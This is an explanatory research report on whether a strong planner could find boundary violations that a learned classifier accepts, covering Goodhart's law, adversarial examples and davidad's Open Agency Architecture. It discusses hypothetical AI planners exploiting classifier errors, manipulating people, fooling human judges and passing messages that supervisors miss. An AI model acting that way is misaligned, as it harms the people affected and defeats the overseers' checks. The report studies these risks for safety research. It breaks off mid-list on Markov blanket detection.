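# Can a strong optimizer find violations that a learned agent-boundary classifier accepts?

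## Agent boundaries, learned classifiers and Goodhart's law

An agent boundary is the part of the world through which influence passes between the inside of a living system and its environment. Examples include a cell's membrane, a person's skin and senses, and a country's border. Some AI safety researchers hope to use such boundaries to limit what powerful AI systems may do, including David Dalrymple (known as davidad) in his Open Agency Architecture proposal. The system could pursue its task in any way that did not violate anyone's boundary.

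Training a model is an obvious way to judge whether a plan violates anyone's boundary. Suppose a hospital's planning system must raise a city's vaccination rate and may carry out any plan that the model labels "no one's boundary violated". It can send letters, open evening clinics or pay for taxis. The model will presumably reject a plan in which staff hold people down. But the planner searches through many plans, and one may be to vaccinate patients while they are under anaesthetic for another operation, with a line about it deep in the admission form. If the model accepts that plan, and it raises the rate more than the other accepted plans, the planner will choose it. The result is an accepted violation, a state that the model labels as intact even though someone's boundary has been violated. How likely a strong search is to end in one depends on what a boundary is, how trained models fail,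 and what happens to an imperfect measure when it is optimized.

### Critch's definition of a boundary

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gives a definition precise enough to argue about. A living system, for him, is a part of the world with a boundary that approximately separates its interior from everything else. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward, and boundary and interior together make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going. He splits the state of the world into four variables:

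- V, the viscera: whatever is inside, such as organs and thoughts.
- A, the active boundary: features that the inside mostly controls, such as a moving hand or a speaking mouth.
- P, the passive boundary: features that the environment mostly controls, such as light on the retina.
- E, the environment: all the rest.

The world moves in steps, each depending only on the step before. With a perfect boundary, E at one moment can affect V and A at the next only by way of P. Critch measures departures from this with conditional mutual information, I(X ; Y | Z), which is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. He defines infiltration as

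Infil = Agg over t of I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

An observer who knows everything about a person's internal state, actions and sensory inputs at this moment can try to forecast the person's internal state and actions a moment later. If also knowing the state of the rest of the world improves that forecast, something is affecting the person by a route other than the senses. "Agg" stands for any way of combining all the moments into one number, such as an average or a maximum. The choice matters because an average over eighty years barely registers a single stab wound, while a maximum registers it in full.

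Exfiltration is the mirror image, the influence of the inside on the outside by routes other than action:

Exfil = Agg over t of I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of Critch's post, gives examples. In ordinary perception, light reaches the eyes and the eyes inform the brain. An airborne virus that a person cannot keep out is infiltration, and mind-reading would be exfiltration. For real people, neither infiltration nor exfiltration is ever quite zero, so a practical rule would have to set how much of each is too much.

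In the comments on Critch's post, Scott Garrabrant objected that the split into active and passive is not obviously natural, since both sides or neither may control some parts of a boundary. Critch suggested settling such cases with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant found a forced division a little too approximate.

For anyone who wants to build a classifier, a more important gap is that the infiltration formula doesn't count anything that arrives through the senses. Threats and careful manipulation arrive through the eyes and ears, so infiltration can stay at zero even when a message completely controls its reader. One commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries»* made roughly this complaint, that it helps little to know that an attacker must come through the known attack surface. Many people who label training examples would surely call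 some of these threats and manipulative messages violations, whatever value the formula gives.

### Crossing without violation

The formula and ordinary judgement can also disagree in the opposite direction. Critch describes two paramecia, single-celled organisms called Alex and Bailey. Alex opens its boundary to exchange DNA in a way that leaves Bailey's own decision process running, and that process has Bailey open up too. Material crosses both membranes, yet neither organism suffers a violation. Critch calls this process a decision rule, a function that takes the current V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. Because the rule leaves out E, it can describe an organism perfectly only when infiltration is zero. The exchange is acceptable because it follows Bailey's rule.

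By the same reasoning, an operation the patient has agreed to crosses the skin but is not a violation. *Formalizing «Boundaries»* simply equates violation with infiltration across a human's boundary. Critch's version is closer to what most people mean, so this report uses a working definition that follows it. A boundary violation is an influence that reaches the inside of a system by a route other than the system's normal perception and choice.

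That version is also harder to check, because whether a crossing respected someone's choice depends on how a state came about, and the state itself may carry no trace of that. A scar from an operation the patient wanted can look just like a scar from one the patient refused, so a model that examines only final states cannot tell them apart. A model that examines whole plans has to infer consent from signs such as signatures and the absence of complaints, and a planner can produce those signs without consent.

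No one can avoid the problem by computing infiltration directly, either. Critch's four variables are uncompressed and together describe literally everything in the world. No one has that description for a city, or even for one patient, so any calculation has to use a proxy.

### What a classifier's accuracy covers

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. A boundary classifier learns from examples that people have labelled intact or violated. It then scores each new state or plan for intactness and accepts those that reach the threshold. It can mistakenly accept a real violation (a false acceptance) or reject something harmless (a false rejection).

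The terms "false accept" and "false reject" come from identity checks. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the *false accept rate (FAR)* as the proportion of wrongful identity claims that a system confirms, and the *false reject rate* as the proportion of truthful claims that it denies. A stricter threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. NIST suggests that a good trade-off for unlocking a phone might be one false acceptance in 10,000 attempts and one false rejection in 100,000.

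The figure of one in 10,000 applies to a random person who picks up the phone, not to a thief who has spent a month making a mask of the owner's face. A boundary classifier's test accuracy has the same limit. It is an average over test states that normally come from the same source as the training examples, either ordinary life or descriptions of it, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles states that a search picks by a different rule.

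A classifier's errors can be too rare for random testing to find and still lie close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They took two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained a neural network to tell which sphere a point lay on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then found errors by starting from a correctly classified point and moving it step by step in whatever direction most increased the network's error, while keeping it on its own sphere. The average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest misclassified point was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

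However, the same search found no errors when the data had fewer than 100 dimensions. A simpler network, whose form suited the problem, became provably perfect when Gilmer and colleagues gave it unlimited data. With a million training examples, more than 300 of its 500 internal coefficients were wrong, but it still made no errors on 20 million random points because the wrong coefficients cancelled out in a typical sample. A description of a hospital and its patients has far more than 100 dimensions, and nobody knows the true form of "violated" the way Gilmer and colleagues knew the form of a sphere. The experiment doesn't show how many violations a boundary classifier would accept, but it shows that a perfect test score is weak evidence that a search would find none.

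In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) consider the case where someone may choose the test cases arbitrarily. No classifier that must answer every time can then guarantee a low error rate. Labels far from the training data may be unpredictable; their example is a system that learned to spot abnormal lung scans before 2019 and then encounters COVID-19 scans. Even close to the training data, an adversary who finds a single mistake can repeat it. The same can happen without an adversary if a planner's search settles on one accepted violation as the best plan and returns it every time.

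Their remedy is to let the classifier abstain. It uses a batch of unlabeled new cases to decide which ones to refuse, and if the true rule belongs to a simple enough class, it will give few wrong answers on the rest. The guarantee keeps refusals rare on ordinary cases but allows more of them the further the new cases depart from ordinary ones, up to refusing everything. If a planner's best plans are unlike anything in the training data, the classifier could be safe but refuse so many of them that it is nearly useless.

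### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The problem with searched-for states is an instance of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it, in the version that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. In machine learning, the learned measure in use is called the proxy, and the true measure it stands in for is called the gold standard. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy past the point where the score on the gold standard starts to fall. Researchers have measured this effect in language models.

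Garrabrant (2017) argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) worked out further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. If the proxy equals the true value plus noise, selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. When both parts follow normal distributions, each extra unit of proxy brings on average only Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) units of true value, so with equal variances half of the apparent gain is real. Of a thousand treatment plans, the one with the best intactness score is probably somewhat more invasive than its score suggests. It still has the highest expected intactness if this is the only effect.

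In extremal Goodhart, the search leaves the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. In Garrabrant's example, tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk. A boundary classifier may learn that plans without physical force leave people free to choose, because this holds in all its training examples, and then accept a plan that relies on a new method of persuasion. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

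Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy for the goal without changing the goal itself. For example, people whose boundaries are intact file few complaints, so a planner might close the complaints office to reduce complaints, which does nothing to protect boundaries. Garrabrant's test is whether the effect disappears when one selects among existing situations by their proxy value, without intervening to change that value.

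Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. For example, a lender that knows which features the classifier uses can rewrite its contracts so that coerced signatures look voluntary.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes the scheme because "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and the regressional effect hardly seems to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force here, since in the simple normal model noise only reduces the gains from optimization and never makes further optimization harmful. On the first, it helps to distinguish planners that only search from those that model the classifier and work around it. A planner that only searches can already produce extremal and causal effects, so the classifier can accept a violation even when the planner has no intent to deceive.

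### A score to maximize and a test to pass

Most discussion of Goodhart's law concerns a proxy that somebody maximizes, but a boundary classifier would more naturally serve as a constraint. The planner would maximize some task objective U(s) over states s, subject to the classifier's intactness score M(s) being at least c. This is safer than maximizing M(s) in one respect. If c is 0.95, for example, the planner gains nothing by raising the score from 0.95 to 0.9999, so it has no reason to seek out strange states merely because the classifier scores them extremely high.

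A threshold does not remove the problem, however. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a regulator permits every state for which M(s) ≥ c, and this alone is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects. A planner that maximizes a task objective U over the accepted states adds further pressure. If those states include violations, the search ends in one whenever the best accepted violation scores higher on U than the best accepted harmless state. When violating people's boundaries doesn't help with the task, the planner may never exploit the classifier's errors, but for many tasks it does help. For example, a hospital that asks for consent gives fewer vaccinations because some patients refuse, and any plan that avoids asking and still passes the classifier recovers some of those vaccinations. The search can therefore drift towards the classifier's mistakes even if U doesn't mention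 harm.

Raising c shrinks the set of accepted states, which removes violations that barely passed. It may not remove violations that the classifier accepts with high confidence. For example, Gilmer and colleagues found points more than 2 units from the centre, well outside both spheres, that their network confidently classified as being on the inner sphere.

### Measuring optimization pressure

An optimizer is any process that searches among plans, outputs or states for those that score highest on an objective. Optimization pressure is how far the search moves from ordinary behaviour towards the highest-scoring options, and the usual yardstick for it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If p is the starting distribution over outputs and q the distribution after optimization, then

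KL(q‖p) = the average, over outputs y drawn from q, of log( q(y)/p(y) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. If optimization restricts the system to outputs that together made up a thousandth of what it used to produce, without changing their relative frequencies, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

The simplest optimizer to analyse is best-of-n: draw n options at random and keep the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the starting distribution has a short formula,

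KL = log n − (n−1)/n

which follows from ranking every option by the share u of options that score no higher. A single random draw has u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below any level u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density over the best-of-n draws gives log n − (n−1)/n. Ten draws amount to 1.4 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went from 1,000 draws, about 6 nats, to 60,000, about 10. The number of draws grows sixtyfold while the divergence does not even double.

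Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when each output is very unlikely, as with long texts, but far too high when there are few possible outputs. Their example is a fair coin that scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is, because selection can do no more than make the result always heads.

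A pass/fail classifier behaves much like the coin. If it passes a share a of ordinary plans, keeping only those plans moves the distribution by log(1/a), or about 0.1 nats when nine plans in ten pass. A lenient boundary classifier used as a filter therefore adds very little optimization pressure, and almost all of the pressure in the hospital example comes from the search for a higher vaccination rate.

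KL divergence is still only a rough guide to danger. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards higher reward, produces far more divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimizers. They also point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence. For example, if a planner proposes a particular violation once in a million plans, and optimization raises that to once in a hundred while keeping the relative frequencies of all other plans the same, the divergence is about 0.08 nats. That is less than half the divergence produced by drawing two plans and keeping the better one.

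## The Open Agency Architecture: boundaries as a safety constraint

A planner can exploit a trained classifier's errors only if that classifier judges its plans. People could instead specify in a formal language which outcomes the planner must avoid, and run only plans that come with a proof of avoiding them. davidad (2022) proposed such a design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, with boundary violations as his main candidate for the outcomes to avoid. He wanted a system powerful enough to end the period of acute danger from AI without itself causing a catastrophe.

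### From a world-model to a proof

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which davidad proofread, is a readable account of his plan. The plan begins with a formal model of the world. AI systems of nearly human ability write the model from scientific papers and data, and people check it line by line. The model covers many scales, from quantum chemistry upwards, but includes fine detail only where it matters. For example, a simulated room needs molecules if a robot is running a chemistry experiment in it, but usually not otherwise.

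Nobody knows the true dynamics exactly, so the world-model is a large set of models, and a plan has to be acceptable in the worst of them. The mathematics for this is called infra-Bayesianism. For the vaccination planner, 2% of patients might react badly to a drug in one model and 5% in another, and a plan would have to be acceptable at both rates.

People then specify what they want and what they want to avoid. Language models that davidad calls elicitors help them express this in the world-model's language. Some elicitors also search for outcomes that meet every written requirement but that people would hate, so that people can add the missing requirements before anything runs.

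The next step is to search for a plan by using reinforcement learning to train policies, or rules for choosing actions, inside the simulated world. Stakeholders may want different things, so training produces several policies and a bargaining procedure chooses among them.

Finally, a checker has to verify a proof that the policy meets the specification with high probability. Other AI systems may help find the proof. They can affect how long the search takes, but they cannot make the checker accept a false proof. If the policy passes and the stakeholders approve it, it runs for a limited time, after which people can change course.

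davidad later turned the proposal into a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. In the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024), *Safeguarded AI*, he gives an example of a specification. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

Pr over ω [ for some person v: Harmed(v) if the AI acts, and not Harmed(v) if it does nothing ] < 1/10,000

Here ω stands for everything unknown, such as the weather or who will fall ill. Harm that would have happened anyway doesn't count against the system, because the formula compares each outcome with doing nothing. The formula limits the chance that anyone comes to harm, regardless of how many people do. A plan with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everybody therefore passes, just like one with a 1 in 20,000 chance of injuring one person. The formula is only an illustration, and a real specification would need more conditions,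 but it shows that a proof covers only what the specification states.

Unlike testing, a proof covers every case in a stated family of models. Dalrymple objects to evaluating AI systems on a finite set of questions because a user can always ask something outside the set. A classifier's test accuracy has the same weakness, but a proof avoids it as long as the real world stays within the family. A planner with a proof can still do harm if the world-model is wrong, or if "Harmed" doesn't cover everything people would call harm.

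### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

davidad doesn't try to define everything that people value. His plan rests on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). According to davidad, there is a set of features of finite histories of the world, each with a value of zero or below, that satisfies three conditions:

- People can understand the features.
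- If all of them are near zero, people can be reasonably confident that humanity will very probably survive.
- Technology within scientific reach can keep them all near zero with high probability.

A boundary feature might equal zero when nobody's boundary is violated and fall further below zero as violations become more serious. davidad expects to find a suitable property Q somewhere in a wide gap:

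all the principles that humanity's extrapolated volition would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone

Extrapolated volition means, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Q must be strong enough to imply survival, but it can leave out nearly all of ethics. Kolly and Segerie report his analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels.

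Boundaries are the main reason he thinks Q exists, and he cites Critch and Garrabrant's progress towards formalizing them. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes him choosing "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite target at the time, because it was much less ambitious than "human values". In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he described his ultimate goal as formalizing injunctions against doing harm and disrespecting autonomy, and perhaps also against excluding humans from cooperation.

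A constraint of this kind doesn't cover some very large harms. Cancer develops inside a person's boundary, so a system that only protects boundaries probably couldn't do much about it, though it could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which concerns survival rather than health. The time span is a bigger worry. Kolly and Segerie write that davidad was optimistic about finding requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. They think relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, given how much influence the system would have.

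The decibel analogy also assumes that some measurable quantity tracks boundary violations as closely as sound pressure tracks hearing damage. A sound meter measures almost exactly what damages ears, and the mechanism is well known. For boundaries, people would first have to find such a quantity.

### Human review and learned parts

People are responsible for the specification but would write little of the formal text from scratch. AI systems would draft most of the world-model and help with the specification, and people would review every change, much as programmers review each other's code. The policy and the heuristics that guide the proof search are learned.

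Even the way that the checker divides up the world could be learned. A physical system has infinitely many states, and a checker has to group them into finitely many before it can verify anything. In the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), also by davidad, a reader doubted that this could work for a model of the whole world, since any grouping loses precision. davidad replied that he expects the groupings to be mostly or entirely learned, but that the resulting probability bounds can still be sound. A poor grouping makes a bound looser without making it false. The policy then fails to qualify and never leaves its box, which he calls "a flop rather than a foom". ("Foom" is slang for an AI system's runaway growth in power.)

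Errors in the learned parts of the proof can therefore cause false rejections but not false acceptances. False acceptances can come only from errors in the world-model or the specification, which people review.

A trained boundary classifier could presumably be used to define "Harmed" in the specification, since the modelling language must already be able to express neural networks to refer to the AI controller, which is one. The proof would then guarantee that the classifier reports no violation, with high probability, across the whole family of starting conditions. But if the best plan exploited one of the classifier's mistakes, it would violate a boundary and still be certified. Human review wouldn't help much, because nobody can read a network's weights line by line and see what it classifies as harm.

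This is a strong reason for humans to keep control of the definition, and davidad gives a related one. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he argues that a policy learns to fool people when it optimizes for their approval. His plan uses human reactions to simulated outcomes only to discover safety properties that the specification omits. The policy is trained to satisfy the written specification, so training doesn't reward it for looking good to a human judge or a model of one.

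A written rule can also be exactly right. For the two spheres in the experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, one line of code that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 classifies every point correctly, so no search can find an error. But somebody has to know the rule first. If the written definition of a violation is only a proxy, Goodhart's law applies to it as it does to a trained model, and the proof guarantees only that the plan satisfies the proxy.

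A commenter who summarized the 2022 post similarly argued that anything able to find the policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. According to the summary, the hope is that the set of world-models is broad enough for at least one to expose a malicious policy's trick, so that the policy fails in the worst case and the proof fails too. This might work well against errors about how the world behaves, but it does nothing about an error in the definition of harm, because every model would use the same definition.

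davidad also wants to limit how hard the system optimizes. *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes scoring success as bounded, or simply as yes or no, and capping the probability that the system tries to reach at something like 98%. Otherwise it could always raise the probability a little by gaining more power. The score would also fall as the world diverged from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. All of these reduce optimization pressure, which makes it less likely that the search reaches a hole in the definition, though the hole is still there.

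### When an action pierces a boundary

The specification needs a definition of a violation that a computer can evaluate. davidad sketched one in the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), after a reader asked whether seven different actions would count as piercing an agent's boundary, or "membrane". The post suggests that much of an agent's safety could consist of keeping this boundary intact.

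His test compares two models of the person. In the boundary model, the outside world affects the inside only through the usual channels, such as the senses. The freer model uses the same variables but allows any influence to cross. The boundary model is an abstraction, so its boundary need not coincide with a surface in space such as the skin. An action pierces the boundary if it causes the boundary model to predict worse, relative to the best freer model, than it would have done without the action:

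gap = error of the boundary model − error of the best freer model

piercing = gap if the action happens − gap if it doesn't

davidad doesn't fix a measure of error. With the usual logarithmic score, and if both models are the best of their kind, the gap is the same quantity as Critch's infiltration. But davidad's verdicts rely on a model of how people typically behave, which lets the test catch some things that arrive through the senses. Ordinary speech that distracts someone probably doesn't pierce a boundary, in his view. A sound that damages the listener does, and so do certain stimuli too extreme for the typical model to cover.

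He thinks encasing someone's house in concrete while they are inside would "probably" count as a boundary violation. The boundary model assumes that people can normally walk between nearby streets. Suppose it gives a woman a 90% chance of leaving home today, and the concrete keeps her in. Its error is −log 0.1, about 2.3 nats, whereas the freer model can take the concrete into account and makes no error. The two models would have predicted equally well on an ordinary day, so the concrete has raised the gap between their errors by about 2.3 nats.

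If she is already a prisoner in the house, however, the boundary model is already wrong by 2.3 nats, and a second layer of concrete does not increase the error. davidad accepts this consequence. The result seems plainly wrong as a way to judge the treatment of prisoners, since the second layer may end her last chance of rescue. A planner searching for violations that pass the test could also target people who are already locked up or sedated. The test protects them least because the boundary model already predicts them poorly.

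The test could miss the vaccination under anaesthetic for a similar reason. An injection that leaves an unconscious patient with a slightly sore arm hardly affects the predictions of a boundary model that tracks movements and decisions, but it clearly affects those of a model that tracks antibodies. The result depends on which variables the model includes, and the calculation doesn't take the patient's lack of consent into account.

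Destroying all of someone's food sources is "almost surely not" a piercing, according to davidad, because the ordinary model of a person predicts quite well what happens to someone who has nothing to eat. So the test passes an action that could easily kill. To cover such cases, he says the specification needs a handful of positive goals alongside its prohibitions, such as clean water, sustenance and a hospitable atmosphere. Giving someone food they would have bought anyway is probably fine too, provided they can refuse it as usual.

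Withholding a cure from a dying person is "definitely not" a piercing, because an omission isn't a counterfactual impact. Many people would still call it a serious wrong. davidad's 2022 post limits this rule to an initial period, when the system is building infrastructure across the planet and is scored only on its own impact. After that, a disease the system failed to stop would presumably also lower the score.

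Another reader raised the case of a virus, which usually enters a cell without breaking its membrane because the cell's own machinery lets it in. Nutrients get in too, so the definition has to explain why only the virus's entry is a violation, without referring to what the cell prefers. The prediction-error test doesn't settle this, because the result depends on which cells the model was trained on. A model of a healthy cell predicts badly once the virus takes over, so the infection counts as a violation, but a model trained on enough infected cells predicts the takeover accurately, so the infection may not count.

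### Persuasion

A model of people has the same problem with advertising, which davidad admits is a weak point. He says that offering somebody a bad trade because they have just seen another company's advertisement is "definitely not" a piercing, since the system only exploits a tendency it didn't create. If the system shows the advertisement itself, his answer is "maybe". An advertisement that works on people in familiar ways passes, because the model of typical human interactions already predicts its effect. He adds that the familiar patterns in advertising are already pretty bad.

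The test measures whether an influence is surprising, but manipulation can be predictable. The more accurately the boundary model describes how people respond to flattery or false urgency, the less prediction error a manipulative message causes, so better data about human weaknesses would let more manipulation pass the test. A planner under this constraint would have a reason to choose familiar forms of persuasion that reliably work over strange new ones.

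davidad suggests two extra safeguards. One is a criterion for deception, which would require modelling people's minds as beliefs about the world, and he concedes that this isn't fully accurate science. The other is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with humans at all. AI supervisors of human-level ability, working in isolation, would examine each proposed action, and the system would have to drop any that they could interpret as a meaningful message.

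One reader replied that such a ban is unlikely to be considered, because countries already use these systems as weapons in economic competition. The plan also has a technical problem, because at its weakest point it relies on supervisors that are learned judges, the kind of component it was supposed to avoid. A search that does better by influencing people would tend to find actions that carry a message to their human targets but look meaningless to the supervisors.

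Under *A list of core AI safety problems*, another commenter pressed the point with a scenario in which AI-powered propaganda makes everyone effectively insane. Checking whether an argument misleads people seems to require knowing what is true and what people really value, which is close to the full problem the plan tries to avoid. davidad answered that the superintelligent system argues only that its policy satisfies the specification, never about values, and that people settle the values earlier, with help from AI systems no smarter than they are. Deliberate misuse of a superintelligence would remain possible, and he treats that as a separate problem.

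To prevent accidental propaganda, he relies on the penalty for diverging from a world without powerful AI, together with deep uncertainty in the world-model about human behaviour. If the system cannot predict what people will do, its best way to keep the worst-case divergence small is to leave them alone. The commenter asked how anyone would define divergence when anything the system does will have countless small side effects on people's lives. The question seems fair, because a strict penalty would forbid nearly everything, and a loose one would need some other way to tell propaganda from ordinary side effects.

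### Objections to any definition of a boundary

Some critics think the problem goes deeper than a few misclassifications. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* imagines that Bob wants to hurt Steve, whose boundary an AI system protects. Bob can create minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer, without telling Steve. Nothing crosses Steve's boundary, and predictions about what is inside it remain just as accurate. People could add a rule against this, but a clever AI can find methods that no human would think of, so fixing every hole that humans can find would probably be worthless against an AI trying to hurt Steve.

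The commenter limits the argument to an AI that already wants to hurt someone, and says that boundaries may still be useful against other dangers. Most planners would presumably be more like the vaccination planner, which isn't trying to hurt its patients. Fixing the known holes helps somewhat against such a planner, because it only uses holes that lie on the way to its goal. But it can still find new ones without malice, since a stronger search examines more plans, including some that the specification's writers never considered. The architecture's best defense is the elicitors' search for bad outcomes before deployment, which helps only to the extent that it can keep up with the planner's search.

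A different commenter suspects that every precise definition either leaves easily stated ways to torture or destroy an agent without piercing its boundary, or is unworkable among many similar agents. For example, someone could define their boundary as their entire state. Then nobody could harm them without piercing it, but everyone would pierce everyone else's boundary all the time, and some notion of implied consent would be needed to separate acceptable piercings from harmful ones. The commenter concludes that no reasonably precise definition can be useful for analysis and also come close to guaranteeing safety.

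Another reader replied that this is a claim about all possible definitions, with no proof. The reader then offered a similar but more formal conjecture that most properties that mention only the boundary's state will either let an adversary damage the inside or restrict the agent so much that the restriction is itself damage.

The food example supports half of the original objection, because cutting off someone's food is an easily stated way to kill them without piercing any boundary. The example doesn't refute the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which allows other requirements besides boundaries. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad agrees that protecting boundaries won't be sufficient and that people would need a manageably small set of other requirements. But each requirement added in response to a counterexample makes it a little harder to believe that the list is complete.

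A boundary constraint could also have the opposite problem and forbid too much. In the dialogue, davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. A system that protected boundaries too strictly would stop the operation. The remedy would be what davidad calls "boundary protocols", Critch's idea that agents can agree to open their boundaries to each other. davidad thinks these would be strictly better than his own version, but he didn't see how to work out the mathematics.

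The formal test does not yet account for consent, which separates surgery from assault. A specification could make an exception for consent, but someone would first have to define it formally. A reader of the dialogue raised harder cases, asking whether euthanasia is always a violation and how much ethanol one person can give another before it becomes one. Such questions may have no single answer, in which case a specification can only record what some group of people decided.

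### What happened to the programme

The plan depends on proofs about models far larger than anyone has verified. Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but that model-checking for agents trained by reinforcement learning still worked only in simple environments. davidad thought that building the world-model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post found that very implausible, and doubted that the approach could produce even a robot factory with a proof of safety. One of the post's authors, reviewing it later, was most concerned that after two years nobody had built a prototype, not even a toy version in a video game.

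ARIA's programme originally had three technical areas, for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In November 2025, ARIA dropped the second phase of Technical Area 2, which would have funded a dedicated machine-learning team, and put the £18 million into a broader toolkit for formal modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that he would more likely than not have selected no team, because he now expected ordinary progress in AI to deliver many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop.

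Applications moved from physical systems such as power grids towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is backed by £59 million and is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. davidad has become its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann is now programme director.

Agent boundaries are no longer part of the plan. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis already left them out and used the general word "harmed". The current thesis, Ammann (2026), *Safeguarded AI*, doesn't mention them either, and uses the word "boundary" only for organizations and for the line between hardware and software. It still describes specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, but doesn't say how to define harm to a person. Ammann does recognize that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, the difficulty shifts to the specifications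 and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully because trust now rests mainly on them.

Cybersecurity is an easier place to start. davidad's leading example is a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Engineers design the firewall and can state in advance which traffic it must block, but nobody designed the boundary between persuasion and manipulation. A verified firewall would show that the tools work but would be little evidence that people can write down what it means to violate a person's boundaries.

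davidad himself has moved away from formal verification as the main route to alignment, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) reports. In *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether there is a natural concept of goodness, he says that the most efficient way for an AI system to become strategically capable turns out to involve learning basically all human concepts and correcting them. He now thinks that this makes alignment much easier than he had expected. If he is right, a trained model may come to understand violations better than any definition that people could write by hand. It could still accept some of the odd plans that a strong search turns up.

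## Algorithms that find boundaries in data

davidad's prediction-error test needs a model of a person in which somebody has already drawn the boundary. Several researchers have written algorithms that find boundaries in recorded data, without any examples labelled by people. These algorithms are the nearest existing things to a learned boundary classifier, although they do only half of its job. They locate a boundary, and something else would have to judge whether a plan violates it.

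Most of them look for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside statistically. Suppose a woman sits in a windowless room and hears about the world only by telephone. Someone who knows everything said in the calls learns nothing more about her mood by also checking the weather. The calls are then a Markov blanket between the woman and the weather. With z for the inside, s for the outside and b for the blanket, the condition is

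p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) · p(z | b)

Critch's infiltration measures how far a real boundary falls short of this ideal in the inward direction, from one moment to the next.

### Dynamic Markov blanket detection

Flames and living cells keep exchanging material with their surroundings, so an algorithm that permanently assigns each particle to one side of a boundary cannot follow them. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) lets the assignment change over time. Its algorithm takes a measurement yᵢ(t) of each small element i at each time t. For a burning fuse, the elements are 200 points along its length, and each measurement records the temperature, fuel and oxidizer at one point. The data include no labels for which points are burning. The user sets only how many objects the model may contain and how much detail it may use for each.

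The model explains the measurements with two kinds of hidden quantity:

- Summary variables s, b and z describe the overall state of the environment, the boundary and the interior.
- A label ωᵢ(t), equal to S, B or Z, assigns each element to one of the three at each moment.

The summary variables change by a linear rule plus random noise. The next s depends only on the current s and b, and the next z only on the current z and b, while the next b may depend on all three. The environment (s) and interior (z) can therefore affect each other only through the boundary (b). The labels are restricted in a similar way. A sugar molecule may pass from outside a cell to the inside, but the model has to label it as boundary on the way.

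Fitting the model means estimating the labels, the summary variables and the parameters of the rules, none of which anyone has observed. The algorithm works in rounds:

1. It takes the current estimates of s, b and z and computes how probable each label is for every element.
2. It takes those probabilities and re-estimates the paths of s, b and z over the whole recording.
3. After repeating the first two steps, it updates the parameters and starts the next round.

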